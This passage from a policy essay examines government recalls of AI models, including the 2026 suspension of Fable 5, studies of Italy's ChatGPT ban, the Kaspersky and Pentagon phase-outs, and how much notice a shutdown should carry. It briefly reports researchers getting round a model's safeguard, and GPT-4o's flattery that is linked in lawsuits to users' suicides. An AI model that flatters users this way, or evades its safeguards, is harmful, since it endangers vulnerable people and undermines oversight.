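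Legion is an American company, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The order targeted them directly, so they would still have had no access even if Anthropic had found a way to restore it for Americans. Fable 5 was still off for everyone when Legion sued, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported the next day. Thubron writes incorrectly that Anthropic had already restored the model with nationality checks.

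Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. Its lawyers had reason to use such strong language, because American courts grant a preliminary injunction only to someone who is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair later.

Anthropic was not a party to the case. When Bloomberg asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" and committed to working with it, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic was then negotiating with the administration for the return of its models and had little to gain from a customer suing the government. Legion was not part of those talks, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways it could press its own interests.

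Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was "never just about Legion" but about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on that question. The next customer's suit will probably also end without a ruling, because a suspension of a few weeks is likely to be over before a court can decide, and a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its model is back.

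### Dependence on a model three days old

Legion's team lost the best tool available for its job, but The Next Web's statement that the team lost its ability to do that job seems too strong. Legion presumably had a working platform before Fable 5 launched, so an older model must have been running it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The argument about competition is also weaker than it looks, because every rival that used Fable 5 lost it on the same evening. The only competitors Legion could fall behind were those that used other makers' models, and the order did not stop Legion from buying those models itself.

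Legion would have had a much better case if the suspension had become a lasting nationality rule. A competitor with an all-American staff could then have used Fable 5 while Legion's Canadian staff could not. In late June nobody outside the negotiations knew whether that would happen, and a small company with foreign developers had good reason to fear it.

A business's plans can also depend on a new model. The business may have promised investors a product that older models cannot support, or spent the launch week rebuilding its software around the new one. A recall then disrupts its schedule even though its existing product still works. Legion may have been in this position, but the public accounts of its complaint give no figures for lost customers, revenue or working time.

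### What happened to work during Italy's ChatGPT ban

In 2023, an order from the Italian privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks. Few people expected it, and neighbouring countries kept the service, so economists had an unusually clean test of dependence. They could compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If programmers everywhere slow down before Easter, for example, the comparison removes that slowdown and leaves whatever was specific to Italy.

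Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On an average day, about 2.4% of those who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. In Italy the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, over the first two working days of the ban, and the effect had gone by the third. This is the basis for the best-known result, that Italian programmers' output fell by half, although the figure covers only releases by this group. The users' total activity did not measurably change.

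A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no clear effect on overall output, but their margin of error does not rule out a fall of about 4% in the chance that a programmer did any productive work on a given day. The one clear loss was in closing "issues", the entries programmers use to track bugs and requests. The daily chance of closing one fell by about a third from 1.4%.

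Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT for a few days. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise, and cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. They counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account since 2017 as less experienced, which is a crude measure because a veteran can join late.

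Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than the economists would have expected without the ban. Over the week, use of the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. These figures are signs of evasion but don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT. If many did, the study understates the effect of a complete loss.

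A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a larger loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity, a combined measure of new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's work rose by 9.6%.

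Bonabi and colleagues also found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The different lengths of time studied may explain this. A beginner can finish a half-written program in two days without help, perhaps faster with fewer distractions, but will get stuck more often over four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the beginners' improvement shrank within days. The longer study is the better guide to a suspension like the one in June, though it also counts pieces of work and doesn't measure their value.

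### What investors feared

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on share prices. They rated each industry's exposure by how many of its workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, then compared exposed Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse over the four weeks of the ban, and the gap was larger for smaller and younger companies.

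That figure is much too large to represent four weeks of lost work. Suppose a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits. If the ban wiped out a full month's profit, the company would lose 1/180 of its value, or about 0.6%. Most of the 9% must therefore reflect something else, such as fear that Italy or the EU would restrict AI for years. Bertomeu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. They found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, and warn that nobody can say accurately what the market would have done without the ban.

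The 9% comes from a working paper. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts based in Italy published fewer profit forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth. The comparison between analysts is better evidence of interrupted work than the 9%, because both groups covered the same companies and only one had lost ChatGPT.

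### Outages and the June suspension

Ordinary technical failures offer many more cases to study than government orders do. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) records 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 303 failures of Anthropic's services that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, about 838 hours in total. These failures lasted less than three hours on average, and the June suspension lasted more than 150 times as long.

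Customers often have to cope with outages. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the number of days with exceptionally many complaints about four major AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the increase may come from growth in the number of users.

The earliest outage study, by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, examined eight ChatGPT failures during American stock market hours in 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*. The marked decline began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders. Volume fell more for companies that had published news that day.

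Wu studied people who write programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain publicly records each program's release and its trades, so Wu could separate building software from running it. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and it was at 66% two days later. By the third day it was probably above normal, as the delayed work came out. Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts than usual released a new program. Programs already running kept trading as usual.

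This is consistent with an outage delaying new software but not affecting finished software, unless the finished software calls a model while it runs. The trading programs in Wu's study don't, because they have to act within milliseconds and a language model is too slow. A customer-service assistant built on Fable 5 would have stopped working when the model did. Wu cannot see which traders used which AI tools, or say what an outage longer than a day would do.

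Only one study seems to have measured the effects of the June suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 26 May to 16 July. The suspension did not slow down the 302 affected developers, who opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned.

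The developers had noticed the new model. Some programming tools add a line to a change crediting the AI that helped write it. Among developers who remained active during the suspension, 16.5% of pull requests credited Claude in the three days after the launch. The share dropped to 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before the release, and recovered only to 8.1% after Fable 5 came back. For the other requests, nobody can tell which tool, if any, the developer used. The number of requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, and developers could have kept it up by working longer hours.

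| Study | What people lost, and for how long | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | ChatGPT in Italy, first four working days | no clear change in programmers' overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT in Italy, four weeks | programmers' output down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | ChatGPT in Italy, four weeks | exposed companies' shares about 9% lower |
| Chong | ChatGPT, 18 minutes to four hours | US share trading down about 10% |
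| Wu | Anthropic's or OpenAI's services, eight hours | accounts releasing new trading programs down 15% over four days |
| *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* | Fable 5, about 19 days | no slowdown in pull requests |

The damage from an interruption seems to depend more on whether users have a good substitute than on how many days the interruption lasts. The longest interruptions did not do the most measurable damage. People who lost Fable 5 for 19 days could still use Opus 4.8 and every competing model, while a trader in the middle of an outage has to decide whether it is worth switching for a few hours.

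### Why the 2023 figures may be too low for today

When Italy blocked ChatGPT, the service was four months old, and programmers used it by typing questions into a web page and copying the answers into their own files. GitHub's Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working throughout. So the Italian studies measured the loss of only one, rather unreliable tool.

Agents now do much more of the coding work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted nearly 7.8 million saved code changes that named Claude as co-author, by 185,517 people, in the first 13 months of Claude Code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved changes by 40%, agents that work alongside a programmer took the total increase to 140%, and agents that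 work alone took it to 180%. If removing a tool reverses its effect, losing an autonomous agent would hurt far more than losing ChatGPT did in 2023.

Much of that extra activity never becomes a finished product. In the same study, saved changes rose by 180%, while the number of projects rose by only 50%. A company that lost its agents might see a large drop in the code it wrote and a smaller drop in what it delivered.

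Users may also keep some of the benefit after losing the tool. Wu cites a study in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent and reads only the result is less likely to keep the benefit, because they have had little practice at the work and, in programming, may not know the code well enough to continue it.

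There are also more alternatives now. A company that loses one leading model can buy another of similar quality the same day, which an Italian user of ChatGPT could hardly do in April 2023. So although people rely on AI much more than they did in 2023, they may not rely more on any single model. An order covering several leading models at once would remove the substitutes too, and none of these studies shows how much users would lose in that case.

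### People attached to a model

A substitute is much less useful to someone who valued the model as a companion. Few people can have become attached to Fable 5 in three days, so the evidence for this comes from products that people had talked to for months or years.

Replika is an app in which users create an artificial friend or partner to chat with. In early February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed the companions' ability to have erotic conversations, which some subscribers had paid for. At about the same time, Italy's privacy regulator ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The app stayed online, and users kept their companions' names and faces. But many wrote that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

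Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using users' posts, surveys and experiments. Users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn the old version and think less of the new one. In a survey, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of other products. The results show how strong the bond can become, but people who post about their companions and answer such surveys are probably among the most attached users, so the results don't establish how common such bonds are.

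In late March 2023, Luka partly relented and let customers switch back to the 30 January version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

Users of the companion app Soulmate had no way to get their AI companions back when its owner closed it in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked several dozen of them about the closure for the 2024 paper *Deletion, departure, death*. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to recreate their companion in another app.

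GPT-4o was a general assistant, but some users treated it in the same way. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Users protested under the slogan "#Keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired the model.

Huiqian Lai, also at Syracuse, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign in a 2026 paper whose title quotes one plea, *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work and complained, much as Legion did, that the replacement did the job differently. Others had formed a bond with it. Lai found that the removal of choice was a major reason private complaints became a collective protest about users' rights. Because the analysis covered only posts, the study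 does not show how many users felt distress or whether any suffered lasting harm.

OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also said it had used feedback from those who chose GPT-4o to give newer models adjustable warmth and enthusiasm. In October 2025, it had estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been more than a million people.

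There were also reasons to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had tried to correct the model's flattery in April 2025, and families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to suicides. The flattery that made some people love the model may have endangered others, or even the same people. For someone in both groups, keeping the model is risky, and so is removing it overnight.

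### How allied governments responded

Lutnick's order explicitly restricted foreigners, and the next day Rennolds (2026) reported in *'Wake-up call'* that European politicians were calling for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country can use without another government's permission. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on Sunday 14 June that the same thing could happen wherever people relied too heavily on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). G7 leaders met in France that week, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the allies were unsettled by what they called an American "kill switch".

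Two members of the European Parliament went further. Aura Salla of Finland said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can turn off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky of Germany proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Fortune (2026) reported both responses and quoted the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, who said Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it. Lagodinsky's proposal would spread a cost that few countries could bear alone, but the shared data centres would probably still need American-designed chips, which the same export-control law covers.

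Some descriptions of the immediate loss were exaggerated. Euronews (2026) wrote that European laboratories, technology companies and even some hospitals had spent the past year testing American AI systems for core operations. The order did not apply to most of those systems, and no hospital could have spent a year testing a model released on 9 June. The loss to the UK's AI Security Institute was more definite. The Next Web reports that the institute was still evaluating the models when it lost access. The order shut out one of the few public bodies able to check whether the models were as dangerous as the US government feared.

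Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, objected to the talk of a kill switch and argued that the episode should not be read as a deliberate act against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since none of the official reasons concerned allies. But if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a bank in Lyon would have lost Fable 5 while a bank in Ohio kept it. When the US government began to ease the order on 26 June, it started with American organisations. A European customer deciding how much to rely on an American model has to plan for what the US government can do, regardless of its intent in this case.

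The largest policy plans that commentators linked to the shutdown were older than it, so it cannot have caused them, though it gave their supporters a vivid example. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, on chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, earlier in June. Canada had published a national AI strategy that promised to strengthen the country's sovereignty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes both. The European package was still a proposal that needed approval from the Parliament and the member states.

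There is much less evidence that anyone changed suppliers. IAPP cites a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that were "moving or planning to move" away from big American technology companies because they feared a kill switch. That phrase doesn't separate completed moves from plans, and it covers technology companies in general. After the controls ended, CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the affair had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Chinese models were also cheap, so their growth alone does not show that customers switched to avoid American export controls.

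No government or large company seems to have publicly cited the June shutdown as its reason for dropping an American model. The few recorded actions suggest that users stayed or returned. ENISA went back to Mythos 5 after losing its promised access in June. In the pull-request study, developers named Claude slightly more often after Fable 5 returned than before its release.

Six months is a short time to look for such changes. Governments sign technology contracts for several years, and a ministry that decided in June to find another supplier might not have chosen one yet. A cautious customer may also keep its American model and quietly pay for a second one. That spending would appear in its budget long before any contract was cancelled.

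## Ways to reduce the harm of a recall

Paying for a second supplier is one way to make a recall less damaging. Governments and makers can also decide how much warning to give, whom to exempt and how much of the model to switch off. Those who depend on the model can prepare so that they need less warning.

### Notice and a wind-down period

During a wind-down period, the maker stops accepting new customers but serves existing ones until a fixed date. Those customers use the time to choose a replacement, test it and finish work in progress. Some software companies also schedule short outages, called brownouts, before the final date. If a customer has forgotten that a monthly report depends on the service, a brownout can reveal this while they still have time to act.

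During a wind-down, the maker has to keep paying for the servers, and the danger that prompted the recall continues. The danger may grow, because anyone planning to misuse the model learns that they need to hurry. A wind-down is therefore a bad idea if attackers are using the model to do serious damage, or if one more misuse could be catastrophic.

### The Kaspersky ban

The US government used a wind-down in June 2024, when it banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the ban under Executive Order 13873, the emergency order on risky foreign technology. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, and officials feared that Russia could make Kaspersky steal customers' data, plant malicious code or withhold protection from chosen targets.

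The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its ban on Kaspersky software on 20 June, and its *Final Determination* (2024) phased the ban in over two dates. From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers. From 29 September, it could not send updates to existing customers, and other companies could not resell its software or build it into their products. The ban did not cover training, consulting or threat reports that were purely informational.

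Existing Kaspersky customers had 101 days to switch. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to give them time to find alternatives, according to its *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). They could legally keep the software after that, at their own risk, but antivirus software without updates soon fails to recognise new threats.

Kaspersky could have used its updates to attack its customers, but customers who had not yet switched needed those updates for protection against ordinary criminals. BIS therefore let the updates continue for another 101 days. It could wait because it was worried about what Russia might do one day and had already spent years on the case. The Justice Department had asked for a review in August 2021. BIS sent Kaspersky a provisional decision in October 2023 and considered its reply the following January. Kaspersky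 offered technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations, but BIS found them insufficient, partly because staff in Russia would still have had access.

Kaspersky arranged for an American company, Pango, to take over its US consumer customers. In September, some Windows users found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed Pango's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the transfer, but some said they had not expected new software to be installed automatically. The switch kept them protected, but it gave a company they had not chosen deep access to their computers.

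A hosted model needs an even clearer final date than antivirus software, because a customer who misses the date can no longer use the model.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he allowed six months to phase out existing installations, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Claude stayed on sale to everyone else, so this was not a recall, but the Pentagon had to do the same work as any customer that loses a model.

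The deadline was moved twice from 27 August, six months after the announcement. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, moved it to 2 September by ordering commanders to remove the products within 180 days, in a memo obtained by CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). On 2 April she restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo, which moved the deadline to 29 September (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

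The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work by the deadline. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo also allowed exemptions beyond six months, which only Davies could grant. Applicants had to show that the work was critical to a national security mission and that no viable alternative existed. They also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

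Davies told officials to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Starting there makes sense if the greater fear is sabotage by the supplier. If the greater fear is an interruption, the most critical systems should be switched last, after the replacement has worked in less important ones.

Passing the order down took up much of the six months planned for the phase-out. The Air Force issued its own instruction, which was less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July and gave them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. A contractor that first learned of the order from this letter had less than eight weeks to complete the removal.

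Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A week later Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven intelligence system had used Claude, said the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

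Michael and Sankar were responsible for parts of the change and had an incentive to call it painless. An anonymous official told Vincent that he or she could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the complaint is little evidence about the replacement models themselves. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who built the model.

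Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, which rested on a separate procurement law (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court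 would probably grant one. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy Claude again.

Officials could sincerely distrust a supplier and still think it more dangerous to drop its product overnight, so letting the military use Claude for seven more months doesn't by itself prove that the model was never an urgent threat. The military was using Claude in a war with Iran. In March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Lin did find, however, that the government had no articulable basis for expecting Anthropic to sabotage its model.

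### Exemptions for critical users

An exemption keeps the model running for users, such as emergency services, whose loss of access would endanger other people. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on the list of exempt users before anything goes wrong. In their scenarios, the maker also contacts critical customers who are not on the list and helps them move to other systems or to human operators.

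The users who most need an exemption may be hard to find. A hospital might use a model through another company's records system, in which case the model's maker knows only that company. To exempt the hospital, the maker needs the company to label the hospital's requests or give it a separate account. The list of 26 June was simple, but it named only organisations and didn't include what each one used the model for. A better list would include the exempt task, the accounts that perform it and a review date.

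Exempting some users from a recall works best when the danger comes from misuse by strangers. Exemptions are useless if attackers can take over the exempt accounts, and harmful if the model's answers are faulty. For example, if a model has started giving wrong drug doses, hospitals should be the first to lose access.

### Limiting one ability, and falling back to an older model

When a danger is confined to one ability, limiting that ability spares the most users of any measure short of a shutdown. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all of Fable 5's programming requests to Opus 4.8 on the afternoon of 12 June, as it already did with blocked security requests. That would have closed the "fix this code" route and let people keep using Fable 5 for other work. Programmers would have lost the new model, and some requests would have slipped past the filter. This would not have complied with Lutnick's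 letter, but Anthropic could have offered it during the calls beforehand. The approach fails when filters cannot detect the dangerous requests.

If a maker has to withdraw the whole model, it can automatically redirect requests to an older one. This works well enough for a chat about holiday plans, but it is riskier for software that expects answers in a particular format, so makers could let each customer choose in advance between a fallback and an error message. The maker also has to check that the older model doesn't have the dangerous flaw that prompted the recall.

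### Restoration in stages, and keeping the weights

A maker that is unsure whether a repair works can restore the model to a few users first. If something goes wrong, fewer people lose access again. The other users go without the model for longer, which may put some of them at a disadvantage to competitors who got it back early.

A quiet week among vetted companies in the first stage shows that the service is stable and the new filter doesn't block too much ordinary work. But these companies rarely attack the filter, so the week shows little about whether it stops attackers. The maker needs to pay outside testers to try to break the filter during that week.

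None of this is possible unless the maker has kept the weights. Storage is cheap compared with training, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The maker should also keep the software that runs the model, its standing instructions and its filters, because customers' results depend on all of them. The main risk is theft, which the maker can reduce by encrypting the copy and keeping it offline. Destroying the weights makes sense only if theft would be so harmful that the chance of ever using the model safely isn't worth the risk.

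### What dependents can prepare

A business first needs an inventory of which systems call which model, directly or through a supplier. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings as well as the model's name, including in test systems. A program set to use "the latest model" may use Fable 5 without naming it. The Pentagon's contractors had the same difficulty because, as Breaking Defense points out, a buyer often can't tell that an application relies on Anthropic's products.

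The inventory should also record what happens if each system stops, who may switch to a substitute, and which substitute has passed a test. A substitute from another maker protects against an order aimed at one company, but it may not help if both models run on the same cloud service and that service fails. For the most important tasks, a business can also keep an open-weight model ready or train staff to do the work by hand. If a maker has adapted a hosted model for a business, the business usually can't take a copy of the adapted weights, so it should keep the training examples.

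A contract can specify what the maker owes its customers after a recall, though it can't make the maker disobey the government. A customer can ask for notice as soon as the law allows, a refund of prepaid fees, continued access to stored data, and the right to leave without penalty if a suspension lasts longer than an agreed number of days. The customer should also avoid promising its own customers a feature that depends on one named model. A small business will rarely get a large AI company to change its standard terms, so it may have to rely on a substitute model.

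Financial firms in the EU must do some of this by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to them since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. If a service supports a "critical or important function", the firm also needs a tested plan for leaving it without disrupting business, breaking other rules or serving clients less well. A model that screens payments for fraud would probably need such a plan, while one that drafts advertisements normally would not.

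DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm switches to a replacement. That helps when a supplier raises its prices or closes a product, but a government order to stop immediately would override it. The British bank regulator asks firms to plan separately for a "stressed exit", meaning a sudden one after a supplier fails. A bank should treat a recall as a stressed exit and assume that it will lose the model without a transition period.

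### Why a substitute has to be tested again

Two models with the same overall accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose a bank tests two models on 10,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and each gets 97% right. The first misses 10 frauds and wrongly flags 290 honest payments, while the second misses 100 frauds and wrongly flags 200 honest payments.

A regulator or an internal risk committee has usually approved a whole process, including the model, its instructions, the score at which a payment is stopped and the point at which a person steps in. The bank chose that score to suit the first model's mistakes, so it has to set it again for the second model and show that the new process still meets the standard. Greenberg Traurig also warn that switching models may conflict with promises to customers or with limits on where data may go.

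The bank can do most of this before a recall. It can send a copy of, say, one request in 20 to the substitute and compare the two models' answers, while using only the original model's answers for real decisions. If the two models cost the same, this adds about 5% to the bill. The bank needs to repeat the full test when either model or the instructions change, because last year's pass may apply to a model that the supplier has since replaced.

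### A bank at 5 p.m. on a Friday

In this invented example, a bank's monitoring system holds 1,200 suspicious payments each day of the weekend. A hosted model summarises each case and gives it a risk score. An analyst then needs three minutes to decide, compared with 12 minutes without the model. Eight analysts are on duty, each working seven and a half hours a day. At 5 p.m. on Friday, the government orders the model to be switched off.

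The unprepared bank sees only an "unexpected error" in software it bought from another company, whose support desk has closed. An engineer works out the cause by 9 p.m. On Saturday the eight analysts clear 300 cases by hand and leave 900 waiting. If nothing changes, 1,800 payments will be stuck by Sunday night, including rent and wages.

The engineer is therefore tempted to connect another model on Saturday afternoon. The old model scored risk from 0 to 100, and the software releases any payment below 60 if the analysts fall too far behind. The new model scores from 0 to 10, so every payment falls below 60. The software releases them all, and the backlog disappears. The bank may not discover the mistake until customers report the fraud.

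The prepared bank gets an alert at 5:05 listing the missing model and the systems that use it. The manager on call has authority to switch to a substitute approved only for ordinary cases. Those cases now take four minutes each because the substitute's summaries are slightly worse. Analysts handle the 200 riskiest cases each day without AI help.

| | Minutes per case | Analysts needed each day | Payments waiting on Sunday night |
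|---|---|---|---|
| Model working | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Model lost, no preparation | 12 | 32, with 8 available | 1,800 |
| Model lost, prepared | 4 for ordinary cases, 12 for risky ones | 15, including 7 called in | 0 |

Even with this preparation, the bank pays seven people overtime on the weekend of the recall. It also pays for the second supplier, the tests and the on-call rota every year, whether or not there is a recall. During the recall, it records when it switched models and which model handled each payment, so that on Monday it can review the weekend's decisions and answer its regulator's questions.

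### How much notice to give

Whoever orders a recall should extend the notice period as long as each extra day is expected to prevent more harm to those who depend on the model than it causes. In the invented figures below, they would suffer 100 units of harm with no notice, 60 with one day, 30 with a week, 10 with 30 days and 5 with 90 days. Each cell is the sum of that harm and the danger from leaving the model on during the notice period.

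| Expected harm per day from the model | No notice | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 60.1 | 30.7 | 13 | 14 | 30 days |
| 1 | 100 | 61 | 37 | 40 | 95 | 7 days |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 310 | 905 | 1 day |
| 50 | 100 | 110 | 380 | 1,510 | 4,505 | none |

The first day of notice prevents the most harm because it lets people finish jobs and switch to a substitute. If people who depend on the model prepare in advance, a short notice harms them less, so the government can act faster. Limiting the model's dangerous ability makes each day it keeps running less dangerous, which makes a longer notice reasonable for its other abilities.

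A government or maker should give no notice when no narrower measure would stop people who are already using a model to do grave harm, or who could do catastrophic harm with it at any moment. If someone finds a serious way around a model's safeguards but nobody is known to have misused it, hours or days of notice are justified, with the affected ability turned off from the start. One to three months' notice, as with Kaspersky, suits a danger that depends on what a supplier might do in the future. An ordinary retirement can allow six months' notice or more.

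When officials first have to act, they often won't know how much danger each day of continued use poses. In that case, they can switch off the suspect ability for a few days, publish a decision date, and use the time to test. On 12 June, for example, they could have had Fable 5's programming requests sent to Opus 4.8 over the weekend while CAISI repeated Amazon's tests.

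## Whether a credible power to shut models down is worth its cost

Preparing for a recall costs money every year, and in most years nobody will order one. The money is well spent only if people benefit from someone having the power to shut a model down. That depends partly on whether developers and users are confident that someone would use this power if a model became dangerous. If they are, they will plan for a shutdown; if they expect the power to go unused, it changes nothing until an emergency.

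The case for a credible power to shut models down has three premises: some dangers appear only after a model's release, shutting the model down limits those dangers, and the prospect of a shutdown makes developers more careful before release.

### Dangers that appear after release

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before launch misses problems. The methods are young, and testers cannot try everything that millions of users will. Some faults appear only when a model works alongside other software or other models. A model can also become more capable after testing, because users give it new tools or find better ways to organise its work. In their hypothetical campaign against a small country's government, the company lets customers send more prompts per hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour then become practical, and some people misuse them.

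Fable 5 is a real but mild example. Testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's researchers had found a way around one of them by the third day.

But Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved models that were not on sale. A recall would have had nothing to withdraw in those cases. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition will push companies to play down risks before a launch and rely on correcting them later. A recall power could therefore make early testing worse. Jailbreaks and new uses will still turn up after release, but a recall can only supplement testing.

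### What switching off can stop

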